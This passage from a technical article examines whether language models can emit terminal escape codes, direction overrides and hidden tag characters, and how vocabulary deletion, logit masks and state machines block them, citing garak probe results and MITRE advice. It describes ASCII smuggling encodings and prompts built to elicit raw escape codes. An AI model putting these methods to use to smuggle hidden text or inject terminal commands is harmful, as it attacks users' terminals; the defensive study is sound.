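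| Model | Incomplete pairs | Pairs of ordinary tokens | Same phrases, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 79% | 26% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 38% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Command R | 56% | 9% | 57% |

The last column is the best evidence that splitting characters between tokens causes the mistakes. It covers the same phrases, tokenised so that no character is split. These sequences are longer, and the tokeniser would never produce them itself, yet four of the five models made far fewer mistakes with them. Command R did not improve, and Jang and colleagues guessed that its larger vocabulary was the reason. The test used at most 100 phrases per model, and all five models are now old. It counted failures to repeat a phrase, so it does not show how often the answers contained invalid bytes.

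*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) has since tried to avoid such tokens by changing BPE training so that merges respect character boundaries. This removed the merged fragments and, in almost every test, also represented text in fewer tokens. Ordinary BPE did especially badly on Thai, where 42,831 of 64,000 tokens mixed whole and partial characters, because many Thai characters start with the same two bytes.

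Not every major vocabulary has adopted the change, since GPT-OSS has tokens that contain half of a Cyrillic letter. The change would not make the output safe anyway, because a byte-based vocabulary trained this way still has single-byte tokens, so Firestone and colleagues' theorem still applies.

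## Can a vocabulary make an unsafe character impossible to write?

A developer can make it impossible for a model to write a raw ESC, whatever its training or prompt, by deleting every token that contains the byte 1B. This is a small change, but tag characters are harder to remove because they share their first byte with other characters. Text-direction overrides share their first two bytes with dashes and curly quotation marks, so removing them requires a vocabulary in which those dashes and quotation marks are single tokens.

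Developers rarely remove bytes from a vocabulary. Even the small vocabulary in *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a new model for the Ugandan language Luganda, starts from all 256 byte values.

### How a character gets into the output

Software builds the output by joining the tokens' bytes. A character can therefore appear in it only if one token contains the whole character, or if the character straddles a boundary between tokens. If it straddles a boundary, some token has to end with the first part of the character. So to rule out a character with the bytes *c*_1 … *c*_n, it is enough to delete

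- every token that contains *c*_1 … *c*_n, and
- every token that ends in *c*_1 … *c*_k for some *k* smaller than *n*.

A one-byte character has no first part, so only the tokens that contain it matter.

A blunter method is to delete every token that contains a chosen byte of the character. This is easy to do and to check, but it also prevents the model from writing any other character that uses that byte. The harm depends on which characters those are.

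### ESC and the other one-byte controls

The small terminal vocabulary from earlier has four tokens that contain ESC: the byte token 27 and the merged tokens 256, 257 and 258. The model can still write any escape sequence after the merged tokens are deleted, because it can start with token 27. Deleting only token 27 leaves three tokens that begin with `ESC[`, which are enough to change colours or clear the screen. Deleting all four makes ESC impossible to write, because the model can't assemble a byte from smaller tokens.

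In a tokeniser with byte fallback, deleting the token `<0x1B>` is usually enough to stop a model from writing the escape character (ESC). *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that merges do not involve the fallback tokens, so `<0x1B>` cannot become part of a longer token. Other tokens contain ESC only if it was common enough in the tokeniser's training text to get an ordinary token.

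The same method works for NUL, backspace and the rest of the thirty control characters that rarely belong in text. Carriage return is harder to handle because a vocabulary can't allow its safe use and forbid its unsafe one. Windows files need it, but in a terminal it moves the cursor back to the start of the line, where the next words can overwrite what was there.

Deleting a character from the vocabulary rules out only its raw form. A JSON parser can still turn the text `\u001b` into an ESC character, and a faulty UTF-8 decoder can still produce one from the bytes C0 9B.

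### Tag characters and the byte F3

The tag character for a capital A, U+E0041, has the bytes F3 A0 81 81. In valid UTF-8, F3 can only be the first byte of a four-byte character. It supplies the bits 011 and the other three bytes supply eighteen more, so the code points that begin with F3 run from U+C0000 (all eighteen bits zero) to U+FFFFF (all ones). Deleting every token that contains F3 therefore makes these 262,144 code points, and no others, impossible to write.

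| Code points | What they are | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| U+C0000 to U+DFFFF | Nothing so far | 0 |
| U+E0000 to U+E007F | Tag characters | 97 |
| U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Variation selectors | 240 |
| U+F0000 to U+FFFFD | Private use | 65,534 |

The flags of England, Scotland and Wales would turn into plain black flags, because they are encoded with tag characters. The 240 variation selectors choose between forms of Chinese characters, which matters for some Japanese names. Without the selector, a reader sees the character's usual form, so the text is still readable but the name may be wrong.

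Private-use characters have no standard meaning, but some terminal icon fonts use them for their symbols. Land and Bartolo similarly note that web pages contain characters that start with the byte F4, all of which are private-use.

This seems acceptable for an assistant that mostly writes prose or code, but the deletion does not stop all hidden text. *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for the security scanner garak, covers three encodings. The deletion stops two of them, tag characters and the variation selectors from U+E0100. The third, "sneaky bits", still works because its two characters begin with the bytes E2 81. Sixteen older variation selectors also remain available because they begin with EF, and two of them in a row can encode any byte.

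### Direction overrides, zero-width characters and C1 controls

The bytes that encode the right-to-left override, the zero width space and the C1 control CSI are all too common to delete from the vocabulary.

| Character | Bytes | First byte also begins | Last byte also ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left override | E2 80 AE | Dashes, curly quotation marks, the euro sign | The French î (C3 AE) |
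| Zero width space | E2 80 8B | The same | The Russian ы (D1 8B) |
| CSI | C2 9B | The pound and degree signs, the Spanish ¿ | The Russian Л (D0 9B) |

The middle byte, 80, is also the last byte of the Russian letter р. Deleting E2 would remove all 4,096 code points from U+2000 to U+2FFF, including arrows and most mathematical operators.

Whether to delete C2 is harder to decide. Only 64 characters start with that byte, and half of them are the C1 controls. The other half include the French quotation marks and the no-break space, so deleting C2 would hurt many users in Europe. It also wouldn't fully remove the risk, because some terminals treat a lone 9B byte as a control character, and the model could still write that byte without C2 before it.

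The narrower method from the start of this section avoids most of this damage. To rule out the override, a developer deletes the tokens that contain it and those that end in E2 or E2 80. A token for the en dash (E2 80 93) can stay because it ends in 93. Byte-level BPE makes this difficult because its encoder builds the dash by merging bytes and may need one of the deleted tokens as an intermediate step. If the vocabulary has no token for a whole dash, the model also needs one of those tokens to write it.

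A vocabulary can contain many fragments to check. Jang and colleagues counted 1,320 incomplete tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, and *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* reports that GPT-4o's tokeniser has 874 tokens that mix whole and partial characters.

### MITRE's advice on tokeniser training

In April 2026, MITRE added advice on language models to *CWE-150*, the entry on escape and control sequences in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry now recommends keeping escape codes out of the vocabulary during tokeniser training, either by removing them from the training text or by removing the vocabulary entry that links each code to its token number. MITRE rates the effectiveness of this measure as "Limited", because an attacker might still get the model to assemble a code from several tokens. It rates output filtering as "High".

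Whether that reason holds depends on the tokeniser's design and on which of the two methods the developer uses.

| Design | ESC after cleaning the tokeniser's training text | ESC after deleting every token with the byte 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | Possible, through its byte token | Impossible |
| Byte fallback | Possible, through `<0x1B>` | Impossible |
| Closed vocabulary (BERT, T5) | Impossible | Impossible |
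| Bytes only (ByT5) | Possible, since the tokeniser does not learn from text | Impossible |
| UTF8Tokenizer | Possible, for the same reason | Impossible, but the model cannot end a tool call |

For most current models, MITRE is right about cleaning the training text. A byte-level tokeniser trained on text without ESC characters will not learn a single token for `ESC[31m`, which turns text red, but it still has tokens for ESC and the bracket, so the model can write the same command using several tokens.

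The rating is too low for a developer who deletes every token containing the ESC byte, 1B. Several tokens can combine into an escape sequence, but they can't produce an ESC byte if none of them contains one. The objection that tokens can combine is much stronger for multi-byte characters, because a model with no token for the right-to-left override can usually still produce it from the bytes E2, 80 and AE.

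A developer could also make a mistake while following MITRE's wording about the entry. Encoding maps strings to numbers, and output maps numbers back to strings. In many tokenisers one file supplies both mappings, so deleting the entry removes it from both. If a program keeps two tables and a developer edits only the one used for encoding, users can no longer enter an ESC but the model can still write one.

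MITRE expects little loss of quality, even when users ask how to change their terminal's colours, but it cites no experiment. Its expectation is plausible for that example because an answer normally contains the escaped form, `\033[31m`, which uses only printable characters. A harder case is a coding agent that has to edit a file containing raw ESC bytes, such as a saved terminal session that a test compares with new output.

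### garak's tokeniser check

MITRE credits Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA with suggesting the new text. Galinkin also helped write garak, the scanner mentioned above, with Leon Derczynski, who first described escape codes in model output. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a free program that tests models for many kinds of failure. The advice and the tool come partly from the same people, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

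Most of garak's tests send prompts to a model. One called AnsiRawTokenizerHF instead inspects the vocabulary to test what the model could write. It works only with models run through Hugging Face's software and is off by default.

The documentation of garak gives the procedure. The test picks the first harmless token it finds and records it as a pass. It then records a failure for every token that carries a dangerous escape sequence. With *n* risky tokens, the share of passes is

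score = 1 / (*n* + 1).

The harmless token makes sure that a clean vocabulary gets 100%, and a single risky token is enough to cut the score to 50%. The developers wanted a loud alarm, and the formula provides one. It says less about how much a partial repair has achieved. Here are the scores for the small terminal vocabulary, if the test counts every token with an ESC in it:

| Tokens deleted | Risky tokens left | Score | Can the model write ESC? |
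|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20% | Yes |
| 27 | 3 | 25% | Yes, before an opening bracket |
| 256, 257 and 258 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| All four | 0 | 100% | No |

Deleting the three merged tokens more than doubles the score, but the model can still write exactly the same text. Whether it can write ESC depends only on whether the score is 100%.

Even a score of 100% is reliable only if the test recognises ESC in the form the tokeniser stores. A test that searched for the byte 1B would miss both the stand-in `ě` and the label `<0x1B>` and report a perfect score, whereas one that first decoded each token would find ESC. garak's documentation does not specify which method the test uses, or whether ESC alone counts as an escape sequence.

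A user can settle both questions by running the test on GPT-2, whose token 215 is a lone ESC. If the score is 100%, the test missed that token, and a perfect score for another model of that kind means little. Decoding tokens one at a time would still miss characters that the model can assemble from fragments, such as CSI from the bytes C2 and 9B.

### Vocabularies that keep characters whole

Byte fallback is better suited than byte-level BPE to removing multi-byte characters. Its ordinary tokens consist of whole characters, so only the byte tokens can represent part of one. If a developer deletes `<0xE2>`, the model can write a character that begins with E2 only if an ordinary token contains it. Dashes and curly quotation marks are common enough to have such tokens in most vocabularies, but the right-to-left override usually isn't.

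The developer would then search the ordinary tokens for unwanted characters and delete those as well. The zero width space, for example, could easily have its own token because it is fairly common on web pages. Deleting `<0xF3>` and `<0xC2>` also blocks tag characters and C1 controls, but the model can still write the pound sign if that has an ordinary token. The model loses every rare character that has one of these first bytes and no token of its own, including some mathematical symbols. To rule out a lone 9B byte, the developer also has to delete `<0x9B>`, which removes more rare characters.

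*BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, by Sander Land and Catherine Arnett, proposes an encoding called SCRIPT that has no byte tokens. It represents each character with two tokens. A block token gives the character's writing system and broad type, such as letters or punctuation, and an index token gives its place within that block. Merging then builds longer tokens from the 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens.

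Land and Arnett also allow a block token to merge only with an index token, which forms a complete character, and after that allow only complete characters to merge with each other. This rule cut the average number of tokens that mixed whole and partial characters in their SCRIPT vocabularies to zero, from 6,048 or 8,062 depending on how they split the text. In vocabularies built from bytes, the same rule left about 200.

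SCRIPT filters out private-use and unassigned code points, but it keeps control characters, including ESC, and invisible format characters in a category called "Other". Land and Arnett move only the line feed and tab out of that category, so that the tokeniser treats them like spaces.

This grouping would make dangerous characters unusually easy to remove. Going by their Unicode properties, ESC, CSI, the right-to-left override, the zero width space and the tag characters all belong to one block, for "Other" characters not specific to one writing system. Deleting that block's token, and any learned tokens built from it, would make all these characters impossible to write. Punctuation such as dashes and quotation marks would be unaffected because it is in a different block. The joiners that Persian needs would also remain available, because Unicode assigns them to a different script group.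 Carriage returns would be lost unless the designer moved them as well.

Land and Arnett designed SCRIPT to treat languages more equally, so they do not propose this deletion. They have tested SCRIPT only on how well it compresses text. On their multilingual training text, it needed 0.2536 tokens per character, against 0.2537 for a byte-based tokeniser with the same splitting pattern. They had not yet trained a language model with it, so its effect on the quality of answers is unknown.

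Even this vocabulary could carry hidden messages, because it would still contain variation selectors and the two joiners, which are enough to encode a message in binary. A designer can make particular characters impossible to write, but ruling out all invisible text would mean removing characters that some languages need.

### What deletion costs

When a user pastes a log that contains the byte 1B, a tokeniser without that byte in its vocabulary can fail, drop the byte or replace it. Firestone and colleagues list these options for any input that a vocabulary can't represent.

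Failing is the safest option, but a coding assistant that refuses to open a log file because of one coloured word would annoy its users. Dropping the byte joins the text on either side of it. Firestone and colleagues quote a warning in the Unicode Standard that silently dropping invalid bytes can give the joined text a new meaning, which is especially dangerous in program code. Deleting an ESC can change the text's meaning in the same way.

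Replacement seems the best of the three for a model that has to read logs. Unicode has a printable symbol for ESC, U+241B, which shows the letters "ESC" in miniature. If the tokeniser substitutes it, the model can tell where the escape codes were and explain them, but cannot write a raw one. However, the tokeniser is no longer lossless, so if the assistant saves an edited copy of a log file, the copy will contain the symbol in place of the byte.

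Designers who leave a byte out of the vocabulary also have to choose what replaces it, or the tokeniser may insert an end-of-text token, as StarCoder2's does for the byte F1. Land and Bartolo recommend considering an explicit fallback token for any rare byte that is left out.

These vocabulary changes are easiest to make before training. In a finished model, each token number refers to a row in the network's tables, so deleting token 215 from the vocabulary file does not stop the network from computing a score for it. If the software then picks token 215, it has no text to output, and the user gets either nothing or an error, depending on the program. The developer can leave that gap, or delete the row and renumber every token after it. Renumbering requires matching changes to the network and the tokeniser, and a mistake would garble all the output.

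Removing a token from the draw barely affects ordinary answers. If the deleted token *r* had the probability *p_r*, each remaining token's probability becomes

*p_i*′ = *p_i* / (1 − *p_r*).

When *p_r* is one in a million, the other tokens' probabilities grow by about one part in a million. The change is large only where the model was likely to write an ESC. There, the model may still write the rest of the command, so the user sees a harmless `[31m`. A logit mask has the same effect on sampling without changing the vocabulary, so it is more practical for an existing model.

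The guarantee also depends on the file that holds the vocabulary. NVIDIA points out that common software loads the tokeniser from an editable JSON file, and that someone with enough access can link any string to any token number. BERT has no token for ESC, but an attacker could edit the file so that a common word's number stands for ESC instead. The network would produce the same token numbers as before, but the software would output ESC wherever that word belonged. Anyone who relies on a vocabulary to exclude a character should therefore check the file each time the software loads it, for example against a stored cryptographic hash.

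## When does a model actually produce a control character?

GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for ESC, number 215, but the model hardly ever writes it, because its training text apparently contained no ESC characters. A model can write any token in its vocabulary, but its training determines how likely each one is in a given context. A newer model with a similar vocabulary, trained on many terminal logs, may write ESC readily when the context calls for it.

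### How training lowers a score

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, over and over. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the network so that the token that really came next would score higher and the others lower. With the usual measure of error, the push on the score of token *i* is proportional to

*y_i* − *p_i*,

where *p_i* is the probability that the model gave the token, and *y_i* is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not.

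If ESC never occurs in the training text, its target *y* is always 0 and every training prediction lowers its score. These reductions shrink as ESC's probability falls, so the score never reaches minus infinity and ESC remains possible, though extremely unlikely.

If ESC occurs in the training data, the model learns which kinds of text contain it. Suppose ESC makes up one token in ten million overall but one in ten in coloured logs. A well-trained model will give it a probability of around 10% inside such a log and close to zero in a recipe. A character's overall frequency is therefore a poor guide to when a model will write it.

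### Finding tokens that a model never learned

Land and Bartolo found a way to identify such tokens from a model's weights, without access to its training text. The model computes each token's score from a row of learned values in its output table. Training adjusts the rows of tokens that are never the correct next token in similar ways, so those rows end up pointing in a similar direction.

The method needs a few tokens that the model certainly never encountered. The bytes F5 to FF are convenient because UTF-8 does not use them, and in GPT-2 they are tokens 177 to 187. Averaging their rows gives a reference *u*, and the distance of any other token's row *E_i* from it is

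*d_i* = 1 − (*E_i* · *u*) / (|*E_i*| |*u*|).

A distance near zero means the row points in the same direction as the rows of the unused bytes. For models with separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo instead measured the length of the token's input row. Training often shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the row of a token that never appears in the input tends towards zero.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts that made copying very easy. The first gave about twenty identical examples of a device repeating its input exactly. The second showed the expected form of the reply, then asked what the token meant. The third repeated the token several times. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

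OLMo's public training data made it possible to check the method. The measurements from the weights closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When the prompts were run on all 49,575 tokens, 191 fell below 1%, and 175 of those were in the 2% already flagged as suspicious.

In GPT-2, the token for every ASCII control character except the line feed appears untrained. This is an inference from the weights, but it is consistent with the training text, which OpenAI extracted from web pages, where ESC is rare.

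Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma have many untrained byte tokens for a different reason. Their encoders don't use a byte token that duplicates an ordinary token, as `<0x41>` duplicates the letter "A". The byte token for ESC, `<0x1B>`, usually has no duplicate, so the encoder uses it for any ESC in the training text and the model learns to produce it.

A model can also learn to process a token as input without learning to output it. The weights of AI21's Jamba model show that its start-of-text token occurred in training, yet the model gave it a probability of only about one in a hundred million in the copying test. The token presumably always came first, so the model never had to predict it. Something similar could happen with ESC in a chat model, because developers often train chat models to predict only the assistant's replies. If ESC appears in a log that a user pastes in, the model processes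 it but isn't trained to predict it there.

### Newer models

Researchers still search for badly trained tokens, usually called glitch tokens, but these searches reveal little about control characters. *MUTANT* (2025) applied Land and Bartolo's method to small models built on the Llama 3.2 design, using dummy tokens that never occur in the training data as the reference. Its tokeniser for Indian languages produced far fewer glitch tokens than ordinary BPE. However, the paper compared ways of building long tokens, and ESC is a single byte that both kinds of vocabulary would normally include.

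*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a broader search in which DeepSeek-V3 had to repeat each token in response to two differently worded prompts. To avoid broken Chinese characters, the author first removed tokens with nonstandard characters, cutting the vocabulary from 128,000 entries to 70,698. This probably removed ESC too, since vocabularies of this kind store it as `ě`.

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises three other methods for finding glitch tokens. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of similar rows, GlitchProber for unusual activity inside the network, and GlitchMiner for tokens that make the model's next prediction especially uncertain. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to appearing too rarely in the training text, as Land and Bartolo did.

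Glitch tokens are still a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair them in finished models by retokenising the text locally. This could help with a rare merged token such as `ESC[`, which a tokeniser can split in two, but not with a lone ESC, which has no smaller pieces.

For an open model, a developer can compare ESC's row with those of the unused bytes to check directly whether the model has learned ESC. A model's output is also good evidence. GPT-4o wrote working escape codes in Rehberger's 2024 tests, and the 2026 results below suggest that three open models can too. Unlike GPT-2, all four seem to have learned ESC.

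### Where control characters enter training text

Control characters get into training text from files that people wrote for terminals and printers, and from conversion errors.

| Source | Characters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build logs and saved terminal sessions | ESC, backspace, carriage return | Colours, and progress bars that redraw a line |
| Old source code and plain-text internet standards | Form feed (0C) | Page breaks for printers |
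| Text extracted from PDF files | Form feed | Some programs add one after each page |
| Web pages decoded with the wrong character code | C1 controls | Windows used these bytes for punctuation |
| Notebooks that mix code and results | Escaped ESC | Coloured error messages, stored as JSON |

Wrongly decoded web pages are a source of CSI. In the old Windows encoding for western European languages, byte 9B is the closing quotation mark ›. If a program reads the page as ISO 8859-1, a similar encoding, the byte becomes U+009B (CSI). Curly quotation marks turn into other C1 controls in the same way.

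Conversion can also damage the escaped forms. In the vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese and English model, Land and Bartolo found tokens such as `nConsequently` and `nInterestingly`, which they suspected came from incorrectly processed line feeds. A program may have removed the backslash from `\n` and left the n. By contrast, a program that decodes a notebook's JSON to extract the error messages turns each `\u001b` into a raw ESC.

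How much of this a model learns depends on how its training text was cleaned. The rules for T5's web text kept only lines that end in punctuation, which would have removed most terminal output along with its control characters. The Python library ftfy, which repairs badly decoded text, by default deletes terminal colour codes and most control characters, but keeps form feeds. It also converts C1 controls back to the punctuation they represent in Windows encodings. Source code datasets tend to keep or reject whole files, so an ESC in an accepted file usually survives.

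A rule that deletes only the ESC byte leaves the rest of each command in the text. A model trained on that text may reproduce strings such as `[31m` from logs in its own answers, where they are ugly but harmless.

### What leads a model to write one

The simplest way to get a control character is to ask explicitly for the raw byte, though the model may still answer with the escaped form. A request for coloured text usually yields only the escaped form, because manuals and programs write it that way. JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON, can also cause control characters, as the next section explains.

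Copying needs less knowledge of escape codes. In an example from the documentation of Mindgard, a security company, a user asks a model to repeat a string containing the codes for blinking text, written in escaped form, and the model does so. If the prompt contained raw codes, the model would have to copy the ESC token itself. Models are generally good at copying, and coding agents do it constantly when they edit files, so this is probably the most common way a raw ESC gets into ordinary output. The user may not know that the file contained one.

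A model can also write control characters because they fit the kind of text it is continuing. If a prompt contains half of a coloured log, the most likely continuation includes more colour codes. One code can also lead to another, since a model that has just switched on bold type is more likely to write the code that switches it off. A model may also write these codes when a user asks it to act as a terminal, though chat models more often imitate how a terminal looks on a web page, without any codes.

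Sampling at a high temperature can produce a control character by chance. Temperature is a setting *T* by which software divides every score before it computes the probabilities:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*).

Suppose ESC's score is 20 below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, ESC is exp(−20) times as likely as that token, or about two in a billion. At a temperature of 2 the ratio is exp(−10), about 45 in a million, which is 22,000 times higher.

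But a high temperature also raises the chances of every other unlikely token. If 100,000 tokens all score 20 below the best one, at a temperature of 2 the model is 4.5 times as likely to draw one of them as the best token, and the answer is mostly gibberish. Each draw has about an eight-in-a-million chance of selecting ESC, so a 1,000-token answer has a less than 1% chance of containing it. The chance that such an answer contains any of the thirty control characters that rarely belong in text is about 22%. Real scores vary far more than in this example, and many services discard the least likely tokens before the draw, which makes accidental control characters rarer.

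Glitch tokens in a prompt can also cause strange output. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reports that when asked to repeat the token `Nameeee`, the model gave answers that included arrows, emoji and a pair of replacement characters. Another token, `talagsaon`, could set off an endless run of blank characters. Land and Bartolo found a Chinese character that seemed to make GPT-4o end its text. None of these cases involved ESC, but they show that visible, apparently harmless text can trigger output that a model's developers did not expect.

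### What garak asks for

Two of garak's tests measure how readily a model produces escape codes when someone tries to get them, either raw (AnsiRaw) or escaped (AnsiEscaped). Unlike the vocabulary test described earlier, both send prompts to the model and check its answers. The prompts cover codes meant to do different things, such as make a clickable link or write to the clipboard.

garak puts AnsiRaw in its highest tier of concern and AnsiEscaped two tiers lower. This seems right, because raw codes are the more immediate danger, and a model that fails AnsiEscaped may simply have given a correct answer to a programming question.

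AVID, a public database of failures in AI systems, includes results for several models. AVID (2026) published a result for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in February and added one for rnj-1-instruct, from the American company Essential AI, in March. It also reported on Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it, a small model. The last row of the table shows AVID's result for rnj-1-instruct on AnsiEscaped.

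| Model | Test | Passed | Failed | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | AnsiRaw | 52 of 58 | 6 | 10% | 5% to 21% |
| rnj-1-instruct | AnsiRaw | 46 of 58 | 12 | 21% | 12% to 33% |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | AnsiRaw | 39 of 58 | 19 | 33% | 22% to 46% |
| rnj-1-instruct | AnsiEscaped | 15 of 51 | 36 | 71% | 57% to 81% |

In the reports, the text above each result refers to the number of failures, but the column is labelled "Passed". The label must be right, because the database marks Kimi's score of 89.7% in green and the two lower AnsiRaw scores in yellow. A pass means that garak's detector found no escape code in the answer. The failure rates and intervals in the table are calculated from AVID's counts, assuming the attempts were independent.

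On that assumption, the gap between Kimi and Gemma is unlikely to be due to chance, but rnj-1-instruct could plausibly be level with either. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because prompts in such a set tend to be variations on a few requests, which makes the attempts less independent than the calculation requires. The figures also can't show whether tokeniser design matters, because Kimi K2, which uses byte-level BPE, and Gemma, which uses byte fallback, also differ in size, training text and nearly everything else.

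The two results for rnj-1-instruct fit the idea that models produce the escaped form more often than the control character itself, though the tests use different prompts. AVID's *Database* also lists both tests for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 and Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B. AVID classes all these reports as measurements, a grade below critical.

Kimi's 10% failure rate comes from a test in which every prompt tries to obtain an escape code. Most users never try to, so the rate doesn't measure how often its ordinary answers contain one. Estimating that would take a large sample of real conversations, including the ones in which coding agents read logs. The test also weights all codes equally, so one that changes a colour counts as much as one that writes to the clipboard.

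AVID tested all three models through Together AI, which runs open models for other developers. If Together AI's software removed control characters from the answers, a model would pass even if it had produced them, and it could do worse when run on a developer's own computer.

A perfect score doesn't show that a model is safe either, because a model that passed all 58 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as 5% on such prompts. An attacker may also be able to try more than once. At Kimi's measured failure rate, ten attempts would produce at least one escape code about two times in three if the attempts were independent.

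## What can be blocked while the model is generating?

Whoever runs a model can stop it from writing a raw ESC by masking the logits of every token that contains the ESC byte. This requires no retraining or change to the vocabulary, and it adds almost no computation. Multi-byte characters, such as the right-to-left override, need a mask that changes with the bytes the model has just written.

Rules that force output into a format such as JSON also use masks, and one such rule appears to have put control characters into text that should have had none.

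### A mask for single-byte controls

The list of forbidden bytes has 30 entries: the 29 C0 controls other than tab, line feed and carriage return, plus DEL. In hexadecimal they are 00 to 08, 0B, 0C, 0E to 1F, and 7F. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert every vocabulary entry to bytes, undoing stand-ins such as `ě` and labels such as `<0x1B>`.
2. Mark each token that contains a forbidden byte in any position.
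3. Each time the model has computed its scores, set the scores of the marked tokens to minus infinity.
4. Apply the softmax function and draw a token as usual.

The first two steps run only once, since the marked tokens are the same for every text. In GPT-2, the single-byte tokens to mark are 188 to 196, 199, 200, 202 to 219, and 221, plus any longer tokens that the search finds. The model can still write every printable character, because UTF-8 never uses these bytes inside a longer character. A high temperature can't undo the mask, since minus infinity divided by any temperature is still minus infinity.

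A model can still read ESC when a mask stops it from generating ESC. The mask changes only the network's output scores, so an ESC in the prompt still has its token and its learned embedding. An assistant can therefore explain the colour codes in a log, which it would do less well if the developer had removed ESC from the vocabulary.

But the assistant can't copy that log exactly. It has to leave out the ESC, perhaps writing a printable spelling such as `\x1b` in its place or just continuing with the rest of the command. For a coding agent, it would make sense to apply the mask to messages shown on the screen and lift it when the agent writes a file.

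### A state machine for longer characters

A fixed mask on the bytes of the right-to-left override (E2 80 AE) would also block ordinary characters, such as dashes and the French î (C3 AE), just as deleting those bytes from the vocabulary would. The software needs to block AE only when it immediately follows E2 80, so it has to keep track of the last two bytes of the text.

A state machine does this with very little memory. It has three states, and each byte of output either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is.

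| State | Next byte E2 | Next byte 80 | Next byte AE | Any other byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | After E2 | Start | Start | Start |
| After E2 | After E2 | After E2 80 | Start | Start |
| After E2 80 | After E2 | Start | Forbidden | Start |

A token can contain several bytes, so the software runs all of them through the machine and bans the token if any byte leads to "Forbidden". Which tokens it bans depends on the state:

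- In every state, it bans tokens that contain E2 80 AE.
- After E2, it also bans tokens that start with 80 AE.
- After E2 80, it also bans tokens that start with AE.

Suppose the model writes an en dash (E2 80 93) as two tokens, E2 80 and then 93. The first token moves the machine to its third state, where the mask blocks any token that starts with AE. The model can still write 93 to finish the dash, which returns the machine to the start. If the next word contains an î, the machine allows its AE because it follows C3.

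The software can compute the three masks, one for each state, in advance. For GPT-2 they take up about 19 kilobytes, at one bit per token per state. Blocking more characters often requires no new states. For example, blocking the zero width space (E2 80 8B) only adds another forbidden byte after E2 80. Blocking the C1 controls does require a new state, which follows the byte C2 and forbids bytes 80 to 9F. The pound sign (C2 A3) is still allowed because A3 is outside that range.

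To block tag characters, the filter needs two more states, one after the byte F3 and one after F3 A0. In the second state, it forbids 80 and 81 as the next byte. This is more precise than deleting the byte F3 from the vocabulary, which would also block the variation selectors that some Japanese names need. Those selectors start with F3 A0 84 to F3 A0 87.

Blocking a lone 9B byte requires a larger state machine that tracks every character from its first byte to its last, because 9B is also a valid second byte in the Russian letter Л.

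The machine must also be in the right state before the model samples each token. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used for their byte-level model lagged one token behind, which ruined the Chinese output. A similar mistake can happen when an application asks a model to continue an unfinished answer. If the first part ended with the bytes E2 80 and the machine restarts in its initial state, the model can output AE and complete the right-to-left override.

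### Which software accepts a mask

Developers can do all of this on their own servers. The serving program vLLM has a setting that allows only the tokens on a list, which works as a fixed mask if the list contains every unmarked token. Another setting, `bad_words`, blocks a token that would complete a forbidden word's token sequence. This resembles the state machine but tracks tokens instead of bytes. If the tokeniser encodes the override as two tokens, E2 80 and AE, the setting blocks that pair, but the model can still write the same bytes as three tokens.

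A full state machine needs a logits processor, a small program that can change the token scores at every step. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* documents an interface for such processors in its Dynamo serving software, with an adapter for vLLM.

Hosted services offer less control. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has a setting called `logit_bias`, which lets developers add a number from −100 to 100 to the score of chosen tokens. OpenAI says on a help page that −100 will block a token "in most cases". It is also easy to miss a token. In OpenAI's example, a developer who wants to ban the word "time" has to list one token for the word alone and another for the word with a space before it.

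Subtracting 100 from a score multiplies the token's weight in the draw by exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is effectively zero while other tokens are available. But if another rule has excluded every token except the "banned" ones, subtracting 100 from all their scores leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the model draws one of them anyway. A true mask would leave nothing to draw, and the software would have to stop with an error.

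| Setting | ESC | Right-to-left override |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, list of allowed tokens | Blocks it | Only at the cost of other characters |
| vLLM, `bad_words` | Only if the developer lists every string with its own token | Blocks one way of writing it |
| Dynamo, custom processor | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| OpenAI Chat Completions, `logit_bias` | Blocks it in nearly all cases | Only at the cost of other characters |

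Even `logit_bias` is becoming harder to use. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer Responses interface for all new projects. According to a reply in the forum thread *GPT-4o returning malformed Unicode like \u0000e6 instead of æ*, that interface has no `logit_bias`. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, listed the setting as unsupported for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most of the strongest models are now reasoning models, so a developer who rents access to one will usually have to filter the finished text.

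### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, the software masks every token that would break the rules of a grammar at each step. A grammar is a set of rules for which texts are valid. For example, JSON's grammar requires a closing bracket for every opening one.

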